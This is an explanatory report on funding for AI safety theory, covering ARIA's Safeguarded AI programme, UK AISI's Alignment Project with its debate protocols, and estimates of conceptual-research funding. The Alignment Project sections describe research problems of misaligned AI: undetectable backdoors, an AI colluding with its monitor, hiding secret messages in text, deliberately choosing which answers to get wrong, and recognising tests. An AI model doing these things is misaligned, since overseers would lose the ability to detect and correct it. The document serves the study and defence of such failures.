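| Strand | Purpose | Planned funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Define languages for models, specifications and proofs | Part of the remaining £13 million | 22 projects |
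| Software | Store and check the mathematics, and let people review it | £14.2 million | Continued |
| Social science | Work out who decides which risks are acceptable, and how | Part of the remaining £13 million | Continued |
| Machine learning | Adapt AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers | £18 million | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | Pilot studies by about ten teams | £5.4 million | Continued |
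| Applications, second phase | Working products from two to four teams | £8.4 million | Cancelled in 2026 |

Subtracting the other four sums from the £59 million leaves £13 million for theory and anything else the programme paid for, so the original plan gave theory less than a quarter of the budget.

The theory grants went mainly to university researchers. Grantees in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme include groups at Oxford, Edinburgh, University College London, Pisa and Tallinn, as well as two independent researchers and a few small companies and nonprofits. For the applications strand, ARIA sought product developers and organisations that might use their products. One pilot team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

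### Why ARIA cancelled the machine learning award

In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million machine learning grant. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required the winner to be a British nonprofit with excellent security and at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA ruled out companies and universities as hosts because it didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Dalrymple had warned that research in this strand could make AI both safer and easier to misuse. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

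ARIA then stopped the competition without choosing a winner. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published in November, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to develop. He had already told colleagues that ARIA would probably reject every bid, and when its chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, he agreed.

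Dalrymple's prediction was well founded for proof search, but less so for the strand's other tasks. ARIA later cited a benchmark of 12,504 programming tasks in which language models had to write a program and prove that it met a specification supplied with the task. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language, but only 27% in another. The results don't show that a language model could describe a power grid accurately, or train a controller whose behaviour is easy to prove safe.

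ARIA moved the £18 million from machine learning to what it now calls tooling, which includes the theory, software and social science strands. This put money into a mathematical toolkit while many private funders were shifting towards experiments. But tooling also includes a lot of software engineering, and the call for theory projects had already closed, so the theorists may have received little of the money.

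### The change of direction in 2026

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications strand. Its call *Safeguarded AI* (2024) had described plans to fund two to four full-time teams, each building a product for a different field and delivering a working version or pilot by the end of 2027. The call gave the budget as £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another. The first-phase teams kept their funding until their projects were due to end, and ARIA considered extensions for a few of them.

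On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA explained that it had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That goal made most sense if developers might withhold the riskiest models from the public, and ARIA concluded that events had shown they would not.

By May 2026 Dalrymple had become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, had replaced him as director. That month Ammann wrote in a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

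ARIA had deliberately left verified software out of the 2024 applications call. It considered formal verification (machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification) well suited to a simple gatekeeper, but thought AI researchers already knew it was possible and valuable. By 2026, AI had made the work more urgent. ARIA noted that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the world's most secure operating systems.

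In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important security software and prove that it works as specified. A separate "red team" would get £2 million to £3 million to attack the results. The projects run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for the attack and one for choosing the next target. After the first deadline in July, ARIA kept the call open to new blue teams (ARIA, *Funding*).

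ARIA is funding this work in the expectation that AI can greatly reduce the labour such proofs require. Verifying seL4, the core of a highly secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

The new call is worth over twice as much as the cancelled applications phase. ARIA still gives the programme's total budget as £59 million, so the extra money, roughly £11.6 million, presumably came from other strands. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

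### What the theorists study

A single power grid mixes several kinds of behaviour. Switches are on or off, voltage varies continuously, the wind is partly random, and the controller may be a neural network. Engineers usually describe these things in different mathematical languages, but a proof that the grid is safe has to cover them all. Ammann wants the theorists to create a common framework in which people and AI systems can express and combine such languages.

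Many of the theorists use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and fit together. They want safety proofs to fit together too. For example, one proof might show that a substation is safe as long as its neighbours stay within certain limits, and other proofs might show that the neighbours do. Ideally, an engineer could combine these into a proof for the whole region without analysing everything again.

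ARIA asked the theorists to write a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Under its 2025 plan, they were to give it to the software teams in September 2026. Ammann compared the most ambitious version of the project to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind modern databases.

The framework also has to handle different kinds of uncertainty. In the battery example, the engineers knew only that the chance of a fall was between 0 and 20%. They treated this as Knightian uncertainty, which means they required the proof to work for the whole range instead of assigning a probability to each value in it. Dalrymple wanted a language that could handle both approaches.

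This problem is the one most clearly linked to agent foundations. Dalrymple noted that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who were thinking only about AI safety, had arrived at much the same mathematical structure as researchers studying the logic of computer programs. ARIA later funded Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda through ALTER, the Israeli nonprofit that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported. Another grantee, Fernando Rosas of the University of Sussex, studies world models using computational mechanics, the branch of physics that Simplex applies to language models.

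Unlike agent foundations, most of the programme isn't about how agents reason or what their goals are. The gatekeeper treats the AI that proposes a plan as a black box, and the AI's goals don't matter if the checker can confirm what the plan will do. Shallow Review's summary of the approach, *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, notes that researchers don't need to find out what an AI secretly knows. They do have to decide which concepts to use to describe the world.

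ARIA's theorists are also easier for a funder to assess than MIRI's were. Most work in fields such as programming language theory and formal verification, which have their own conferences and many qualified reviewers.

### Can anyone write a realistic world model?

A proof about a world model only protects people if the model is right. Suppose the engineers in the battery example overlooked the effect of cold, windless days, when the chance of a fall is 30%. The real chance of a blackout on such a day would be about 1 in 380, more than 40 times the limit they proved. The proof would still pass the checker, because the mistake is in the model.

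Before she became director, Ammann answered this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a model can be accurate without being exact. For instance, engineers may be able to show that a machine will stay below 50 degrees without knowing what temperature it will reach. If a model allows for everything that could really happen, plus some things that couldn't, any guarantee based on it also holds in reality. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. Ammann argued that the approach deserved serious investment, but didn't claim that it would succeed or deal with every risk from AI.

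Her reply is logically correct, but overly cautious assumptions can make a model's guarantees worthless. If the engineers allow for a 45% chance of a fall, the same kind of proof can only show that the chance of a blackout is below about 1 in 4. To prove that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need the battery to start with 46 units instead of 7. At 50%, the method gives no useful limit, however large the battery is.

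Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, expected this to happen in most cases that matter. He called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce useful overapproximations or verify non-trivial safety properties. He also complained that advocates discussed simple, closed systems when arguing that the approach was feasible, but current and near-future AI when arguing that it was important. He liked the idea of monitors, but thought they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This last objection is weaker than the others, because a monitor checks the assumptions behind a proof, which the proof cannot do.

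Another commenter asked how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology, which a gatekeeper would need to stop an AI system from manipulating people. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, suggested avoiding such models where possible. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, could make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The gatekeeper would then check each request against the list and would not have to predict which sequences were dangerous. This would work for a machine with a limited set of permitted jobs, but not for a chatbot, because nobody could list every harmless thing it might say.

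The move to cybersecurity makes the modelling problem much easier. Software follows written rules, so researchers can describe what it might do far more completely than they can describe the weather or human behaviour. The cybersecurity call also excludes several kinds of hard-to-model attack, including tricking employees into revealing their passwords. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may still be incomplete and that the people writing it may overlook ways to attack the system, which is partly why it is funding a red team.

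Easier problems may also have less to do with alignment. Hatfield-Dodds thought better software security would be great but "not really an AI safety agenda", though he later said it could be part of one. Another commenter replied that secure computers could stop a hostile government from stealing a powerful AI model. Both may be right, but proving that a firewall works would not show that anyone can model a power grid well enough. The cancelled applications phase would have tested that kind of modelling more directly. Ammann still hopes to fund work on energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme has little more than a year left.

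## What alignment theory does the UK AI Security Institute fund?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) pays outside researchers for alignment theory through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025. The fund invites mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to study when people can safely rely on AI systems more capable than themselves. Its research agenda has a section on agent foundations, but much more of it covers ways to supervise AI systems.

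### Budget, partners and grants

The Alignment Project started with over £15 million. Its founding partners included Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and ARIA. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute joined in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

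Some of the support is computing time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names AWS and Anthropic as the suppliers, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) puts AWS's contribution at £5 million in cloud credits. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR, another founding partner, committed $1 million. Its first four projects each get $165,000 for a year and may get a second year, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

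More than 800 applicants competed in the first round. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applicants. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000, roughly ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's average.

UK AISI had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It gave no reason, and still expected to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving and others from its alignment team had by then left and helped to found Resolution, and their departure may have made a second round harder to run.

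Independent researchers could apply to the first round, and each shortlisted applicant had four weeks to improve the proposal with an expert's help. But UK AISI's *How to apply* lists "clear, tangible outputs" among the selection criteria, and grantees normally received their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. Like short grants, these terms are awkward for slow theoretical work and for anyone without an employer to pay their salary while they wait.

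### What the fund wants from theorists

Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, wrote that a core theme of UK AISI's fund was to increase the number of theorists working on safety, including people who had never worked on it before. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It organised its agenda by academic discipline so that economists, for example, could go straight to the problems they might solve.

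| Field | Alignment question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | When can a weaker overseer check a stronger AI's work? | Improve the rules for debates between AIs |
| Economics and game theory | What will a strategic AI reveal or do, and which rules would improve its behaviour? | Stop an AI from colluding with its monitor |
| Learning theory | Why does training produce one kind of behaviour and not another, and will it last? | Predict when a model will pursue the wrong goal in a new setting |
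| Information theory and cryptography | What can an AI hide from the people monitoring it? | Limit the secret messages a model can put in ordinary text |

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cites a theorem about an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do. The employer does best by paying the worker a fixed share of what the business makes, because the worker then gains only when the employer does. But the proof assumes that the worker can't do anything severely harmful, such as sabotage, and a misaligned AI might. UK AISI wants economists to find the best arrangement without this assumption.

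Cryptographers may be able to show that some kinds of inspection can't work. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the fund's advisers, and her colleagues showed in 2022 how to insert backdoors that nobody can detect in a practical amount of time, as long as a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe. But their method only works on networks with an unusual mathematical structure. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks whether a more general method exists. If one worked on ordinary networks, a company that received a model from someone else could not rule out a backdoor by examining it.

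One problem in learning theory is how to give an AI goals about things it can't observe. For example, people care about suffering, but a model receives only text or other data, and several ideas of suffering might fit that data equally well. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* raises the question of when a system could learn the right idea and, if it can't, whether it could at least learn enough to avoid catastrophic actions.

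### What a judge can learn from a debate

Debate is the problem UK AISI has developed in most detail. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer unaided. Two AIs argue for different answers, a person decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 1,048,576 files contain malicious code, but a judge has time to open only one. The first AI says 37 and the second says 38. The first AI must then say how many are in each half of the collection, and it answers 20 and 17. If 37 is wrong, at least one of these numbers is wrong too, so the second AI picks a half with a wrong number and asks for another split. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single file, and the judge opens it.

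If the first AI lied about the total, an honest opponent can always lead the judge to a file that the first AI described wrongly. If the first AI told the truth, the judge always ends up at a file that the first AI described correctly. The judge gets the right answer about a million files by checking 20 sums and one file.

Complexity theory can describe which problems a judge can settle with help from AIs. If the judge can only do calculations whose running time grows as a polynomial in the length of the question, a written argument from one AI lets it settle problems in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check, such as a completed sudoku. Irving and colleagues showed that with two AIs debating, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer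 scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

Debate can let a judge check claims that would be impractical to prove in writing, such as the claim that White can force a win in a board game. A written proof might have to cover every possible reply by Black, which could take more pages than anyone could read. In a debate, one AI plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game. If White can force a win, a perfect player will do so.

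### Obfuscated arguments

The theorem assumes that both AIs play perfectly. In the example with the files, the honest AI could count the malicious ones, so it could always pick the correct half. But an AI can recognize that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. The first AI claims that the number is prime, arguing that neither the lower nor the upper half of the range of possible divisors contains one. The second AI can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and finding them would take far too long. One half must therefore contain a divisor, but the second AI can't tell which. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 1,000 splits, so the second AI would have to guess correctly about 1,000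 times.

This is an obfuscated argument. The first AI may be unable to find the mistake either, so questioning it won't help. In this case the honest AI could explain its test to the judge, but on a harder question it might have no test that simple. The judge would then have no good rule for long arguments in which nobody can find a mistake. Accepting them all would let false claims through, while rejecting them all would throw out many true ones.

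In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to avoid this problem. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives a probability for each, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then chooses one probability to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose the prover divides the possible divisors of the 600-digit number into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The estimator can't tell the ranges apart, so it gives each a 0.1% chance of containing one. In a simplified scoring rule, the prover bets that a range is empty, gaining 0.001 points if it is right and losing 0.999 if it is wrong. Its average result is

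$$0.999 \times 0.001 - 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0$$

The prover would need the divisor's location to do better, so the estimator can keep classifying the number as not prime without ever finding the mistake.

### What the 2025 protocol needs

The same tactic can hurt an honest prover. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 correct steps, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being correct. Multiplying these estimates gives the claim only a 37% chance, even though each is off by just a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires the prover's argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates can't change the conclusion much.

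An argument is more stable if it rests on several independent pieces of evidence. If five independent tests are each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict is right 99.1% of the time. Lowering every test's reliability to 89% reduces the majority's only to 98.9%. But if all five tests rely on the same faulty sensor, together they are no more reliable than one. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this as an open problem, because an AI could overwhelm a judge with evidence that seems independent but comes from one source.

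Another weakness of the protocol is that the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The proof that a good estimator exists also uses an algorithm that could take exponentially long. UK AISI suspects that this running time is unavoidable in general and wants theorists to find realistic conditions under which a faster algorithm would work. The protocol's guarantee also describes an equilibrium, where neither AI could do better by changing its strategy, and real training may not get close to one. The institute considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in some way, so although the 2025 result makes progress on obfuscated arguments, it does not yet provide a way to supervise a real system.

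### What kinds of project won grants

Public descriptions of eleven projects give some idea of what the fund chose. UK AISI wrote three of the descriptions. Two more come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and the rest from TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), the ELLIS Institute (2026) and Brooks's article on the four Canadian grants.

| Lead researchers | Subject | Type |
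|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economic rules for aligning and controlling AI | Theoretical |
| Ben Van Roy | How training can produce a dangerous, misaligned AI | Theoretical |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Theoretical |
| Zhijing Jin (Canada) | Provable guarantees for groups of AI agents | Theoretical |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | A training method with more predictable results | Mixed |
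| Linglong Kong (Canada) | Whether corrective training can be trusted | Mixed |
| Yonatan Kahn (Canada) | Testing theories of learning on simulated physics data | Mixed |
| Bei Jiang (Canada) | Estimating very rare failures in language models | Mixed |
| LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit | An AI designed to be safe and easy to inspect | Empirical |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Empirical |
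| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | What data reflects people's honest preferences | Unclear |

Of the eleven projects, four are theoretical, four are mixed, two are empirical and one could be either. These labels are rough because most of the descriptions are only a few sentences long. The counts can't be scaled up to the whole fund, because UK AISI picked its own three to show the range of work, and only seven of the eleven are definitely among the 60, as it is unclear whether UK AISI counts the Canadian projects. The list does show that the fund paid for theory by well-established academics, several of them economists, who are not part of the agent foundations community. None of the eleven is clearly about agent foundations, although Van Roy's question is close to one of the main worries in that field.

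### Common ground with agent foundations

On paper, UK AISI was more open to agent foundations than Open Philanthropy, which set a high bar for it in the same year. In its learning theory agenda, the institute asks for a formal account of agents that have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about, and for proofs that still hold after such agents learn or modify themselves. MIRI worked on much the same questions in the 2010s, and the agenda's suggested reading includes *Logical Induction* and several works by Vanessa Kosoy. UK AISI argues that clear foundations would replace "empirical guesswork" with claims that researchers could prove or falsify before anyone deployed a system.

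The institute wants this theory to apply to real systems. It asks for guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware used for the largest models. For another problem, researchers would use Kosoy's mathematics to detect when two parts of a network start treating each other as agents with private goals, then test a remedy on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

Debate theory also resembles logical induction, with the prover in place of the traders. The estimator's probabilities are good enough if the prover can't profit from them, even when the estimator doesn't know the answer.

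Debate theory tries to make honesty the best way to win, but it assumes that training has produced AIs that play to win. It doesn't explain what goals an AI has, and an AI with some other goal might behave well in almost every debate and still do harm. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, the institute's own research agenda, explains that guarantees of this kind would usually allow a small share of failures. If that share is 0.1%, an AI that answers a million questions could be wrong on 1,000 of them. Random errors might be tolerable, but in the agenda's worst case, the AI is advanced enough to choose which questions it gets wrong.

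## How much of each funder's money went to conceptual work?

From 2022 to 2025, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) probably gave less than 5% of their AI safety money to conceptual research. This figure is rough because the funders don't sort their grants into conceptual and empirical research, and the outsiders who tried had to guess from grant titles and staff lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave conceptual work a much smaller share of its money in 2025 than in 2020, but more than twice as many dollars.

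### Open Philanthropy's technical grants

In October 2024 Tom Barnes spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's grants and published the results as *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. He took the grants publicly listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and excluded the policy grants. He assigned each remaining grant to a research area, usually from its title alone, and grouped the areas into five clusters: empirical, theory, forecasting and evaluation, field-building, and other.

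Barnes found $28 million of technical grants for 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. In his summary, he lists interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting and field-building among the areas that shared the remaining $9 million or so. He doesn't mention theory there, so its share that year was probably very small.

Excluding evaluations, technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. The money went to evaluations, which are one kind of experiment, mostly through a single call for benchmarks of language models. The drop doesn't show a general move from theory to experiments, because the shrinking total also included interpretability and robustness.

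Individual grants allow a rough estimate of the share of 2022 funding that went to theory. The clearest candidates are the two grants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which total $1.5 million, or 2.4% of that year's $62.1 million. The true share could be lower, because ARC was also testing language models at the time, or higher, because a grant to a professor may pay for mathematics that its title doesn't mention.

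Barnes wrote that his sorting definitely contained errors. The errors probably affect the theory category more than evaluations, since a grant from a call for benchmarks is easier to classify than one called "general support".

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy agreed with most of the analysis but warned against comparing 2024 with earlier years. Two months of the year remained, and some approved grants weren't on the website yet, so $28 million was a modest underestimate. Barnes's projection seems to scale ten months up to twelve, which accounts for the remaining months but not the unlisted grants. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of technical training from a separate budget, which Barnes's filter would have missed.

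None of these corrections explains the whole fall from $62.1 million to $10.8 million, so spending did drop. The funder may not have changed its mind about the research, though, as Favaloro blamed the low technical spending of this period on a shortage of grantmakers.

### One grant to MIRI, counted four ways

A few large grants dominate Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety. By early 2025, its average grant was about $1.67 million and its median about $257,000. How one large grant is classified can therefore change the estimated share of conceptual work more than dozens of mistakes about small grants.

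In 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7,703,750 in general support over two years. For scale, by one estimate, donors in the effective altruism community spent about $40 million in total on AI safety in 2019, and the table uses that figure as the total.

| How to count the grant | Conceptual research | Share of $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| All of it as theory, in the year of the award | $7.7 million | 19% |
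| All of it as theory, spread over two years | $3.9 million | 10% |
| Spread over two years, without operations | $2.6 million | 6% |
| The same, without software experiments | $1.3 million | 3% |

The last two rows depend on two assumptions. The first is that MIRI spent about a third of its 2020 budget on operations, as it does in its 2026 budget. The second is that half of the research money went to MIRI's newer programme, which included software experiments. This share is a guess, because MIRI didn't publish how its staff divided their time.

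The lowest figure comes closest to measuring conceptual research as such, but it also relies most on guesswork. The highest is easy to check, but it makes funding for theory look very high in 2020 and very low in 2021, even though MIRI was due to receive half the money in 2021.

Mixing these methods can distort comparisons between years. Counting all of MIRI's 2020 grant as theory, but only projects with mathematical titles in 2024, would show a collapse in theory funding that comes partly from the change of method.

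### Counting by agenda

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) starts from research agendas rather than grant titles. For each agenda, the reviewers looked for publicly announced funding in 2023 and 2024. They found $238,000 for three agent foundations agendas: $123,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda; $60,000 for Alex Altair's group, which tries to define terms such as "agency" mathematically; and $55,000 for Tamsin Leake's attempt to specify a goal that an AI system could safely pursue. They found $1.7 million for ARC's theoretical work and $10.3 million for FAR AI, a mostly experimental organisation.

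The contrast is real, but the agent foundations figures are much too low. SFF's late 2023 announcement included $713,000 for Orthogonal, which Leake founded, and $266,000 for James Payor. Together they received about four times the total for the three agendas. The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry and said their entries were bound to contain errors, so the entries are more useful for finding who works on something than for adding up the money.

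Coefficient Giving paid for the latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb Research still names funders and estimates staff numbers but, according to its *Methodology* page, no longer collects funding figures.

Its theory section has nine agendas. Agent foundations, the broadest, has no staff estimate and no named funder. Estimates for the other eight total 14 to 73 full-time researchers, but this range is unreliable because the same person can appear under several agendas, as John Wentworth and Sam Eisenstat do. By comparison, Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 people work on one kind of interpretability, finding concepts such as deception inside a model, and that more than 500 work on the teams at AI companies that adjust models after their initial training.

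The theory section also leaves out Timaeus and Simplex. Arb Research puts their work under interpretability, in two agendas with 10 to 50 people each. Counting both agendas as theory would raise the range to between 34 and 173 people.

Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as a funder of Kosoy's agenda, along with SFF, ARIA and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It gives no amounts, so the support could be small or indirect. But if the entry is right, Coefficient Giving has supported at least some work on agent foundations.

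### Counting people at organisations

Another count, from September 2025, went by organisation instead of agenda and found about 620 full-time staff at 68 active technical AI safety organisations, roughly double the same writer's estimate of 300 in 2022. Three of the active organisations worked on agent foundations: Altair's group Dovetail with five people, Kosoy's Computational Rational Agents Laboratory with two, and Orthogonal with one. Their eight staff made up 1.3% of the technical workforce. The writer treated MIRI's ten-person technical side as having closed in 2024.

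Adding ARC's four theorists brings the share to 1.9%, and adding Timaeus and Simplex brings it to 3.5%.

A count of people at organisations especially understates agent foundations, where many people work alone. Eisenstat, Wentworth, David Lorell and Payor all received money in SFF's 2025 round, but the count leaves them out. Including them would raise the agent foundations total from eight people to twelve.

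The count misses empirical researchers too. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected that many academics work on safety at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. The member also thought CHAI had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed. If the missing academics mostly run experiments, agent foundations' share could be even lower. Either way, agent foundations seems very unlikely to have employed as much as a tenth of the technical field in 2025.

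### A smaller share of much more money

SFF's published lists show that its funding for conceptual work grew between 2020 and 2025 but fell as a share of its grants. In 2020, MIRI, the Topos Institute and the Median Group received $1.28 million, or 24% of the money in SFF's two rounds. In 2025, the six recipients in agent foundations, together with Topos and PIBBSS, were due to receive $2.90 million, or 8% of the round. Matching the 2020 share would have taken about $8.1 million.

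The pattern is the same under a stricter definition of conceptual work. MIRI's two grants in 2020 total $883,000, or 16% of the money, and grants to the six agent foundations recipients in 2025 total $1.67 million, or 5%. Neither calculation includes MIRI's 2025 grant, because MIRI was by then mainly a policy organisation. SFF spent more on conceptual research in 2025 than in 2020, but the share fell because SFF had several times as much money and spent most of the increase on other things.

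Open Philanthropy's support for agent foundations fell in dollars as well, which growth in other areas can't explain. It was paying MIRI $4.38 million a year in 2020, and there is no sign that it later gave any agent foundations group general support on that scale.

The share of all AI safety funding that goes to conceptual work can also change without any funder changing its preferences. One estimate put worldwide spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. The rough figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. SFF supplied about 6% of the 2025 total, but its expected $30 million would be less than 2% of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving was expected to go from $400 million to $1 billion. If SFF keeps giving 5% of its money to agent foundations and Coefficient Giving keeps giving close to nothing,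 agent foundations' share of all funding will fall quickly.

The bulletin doesn't divide the money by type of research, and much of it pays for policy and training. New funders could also change how much goes to conceptual and empirical work. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and was expected to give $250 million in 2026. Its AI programme covers the safety of AI models, which could include either kind of research.

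### The funders compared

The table brings together the conceptual grants described so far. Grants for general support count in full, so those sums are upper limits.

| Funder | First known grant | Last known grant | Approximate sum | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, agent foundations | MIRI, 2016 | MIRI, 2020; Kosoy's agenda by 2025, amount unknown | Up to $14.6 million | High for the payments to MIRI, low for the part spent on theory |
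| Open Philanthropy, theory tied to neural networks | ARC, March 2022 | Resolution, July 2026 | $3.1 million, plus part of up to $160 million | Medium for ARC and Timaeus, low for Resolution |
| SFF, including Lightspeed Grants | Median Group and Topos, late 2019 | Eisenstat, Wentworth and others, 2025 | $10 million | Medium; includes some broad institutes and omits late 2021 |
| LTFF | MIRI and Alexander Turner, April 2019 | Altair's group, 2023 or 2024 | $0.9 million | Medium; few details after April 2023 |
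| FTX Future Fund | Lionel Levine, 2022 | The same grant | $1.5 million | High for the award, low for how much arrived |
| Cryptocurrency donors to MIRI | Jed McCaleb, before 2017 | Vitalik Buterin and an anonymous investor, May 2021 | Up to $23 million | High for the gifts, low for the part spent on theory |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI theory projects, 2024 or 2025 | The same projects | Under £13 million as first planned | Medium; very little is agent foundations |
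| UK AISI | Alignment Project, February 2026 | The same round | Part of £27 million | Low |

Adding up the rows could count some money twice. Open Philanthropy, for example, was one of LTFF's main donors. UK AISI describes its £27 million as support for alignment research of all kinds, and it is unclear how much of that went to theorists.

The table also leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI, which total about $20.6 million and paid for both theory and experiments. Counting half of that as conceptual would add $10.3 million, which is more than SFF has given to all the theorists in its row.

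Resolution presents the same problem on a larger scale. If only a tenth of its $108 million base grant pays for mathematics, that is still $10.8 million, more than three times what Open Philanthropy had previously given ARC and Timaeus combined. Counting the whole maximum award as theory could put conceptual work at around 16% of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026, while counting only agent foundations might put it close to zero.

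## What are the arguments for and against funding conceptual work now?

Much of the dispute is about how researchers discover their mistakes. Critics of conceptual work think that theorists, unlike experimenters, often fail to discover theirs. Defenders reply that experimenters working with the most dangerous AI systems may discover their mistakes too late.

### Can theorists tell when they are wrong?

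In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they check whether a single number goes up. In most sciences, they can check a proof or run another experiment to test their interpretation of the last one. In philosophy and forecasting, they can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. Carlsmith puts research on the nature of agency in this last group, and he considers people's record of judging such work "pretty weak".

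The case against theory assumes that a field without outside checks tends to go wrong and that theory about agents has no such checks. The second assumption is only partly true of agent foundations. Mathematicians can check the proof that logical inductors exist, but they can't check whether a safe AI system needs to resist exploitation by traders, as logical inductors do. The objection therefore applies more to the researchers' definitions than to their theorems. It is still serious, because a correct theorem about the wrong definition may be useless.

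Defenders of conceptual work can answer that some arguments become testable later. Carlsmith notes that this happened with some ideas about deception and oversight. A funder that demanded experiments from the start might never have funded those ideas. This defence is weaker for MIRI's mathematics, because researchers have tested little of it with language models.

### Will today's experiments carry over?

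In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment is a machine learning problem. He wrote that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected the same of alignment. He was very sceptical of MIRI's decision theory and ARC's heuristic arguments. He still wanted researchers to use conceptual arguments to choose methods that might work on superhuman systems, then test those methods on current models.

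His argument assumes that advanced AI will consist of trained networks and that findings about today's networks will apply to it. The first assumption has held up well so far, and there is some evidence for the second. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that training methods developed on small models also reduced misbehaviour in models up to 4.7 times larger. But the larger models were still small, and the main worry is about a system capable enough to recognise a test and plan around it.

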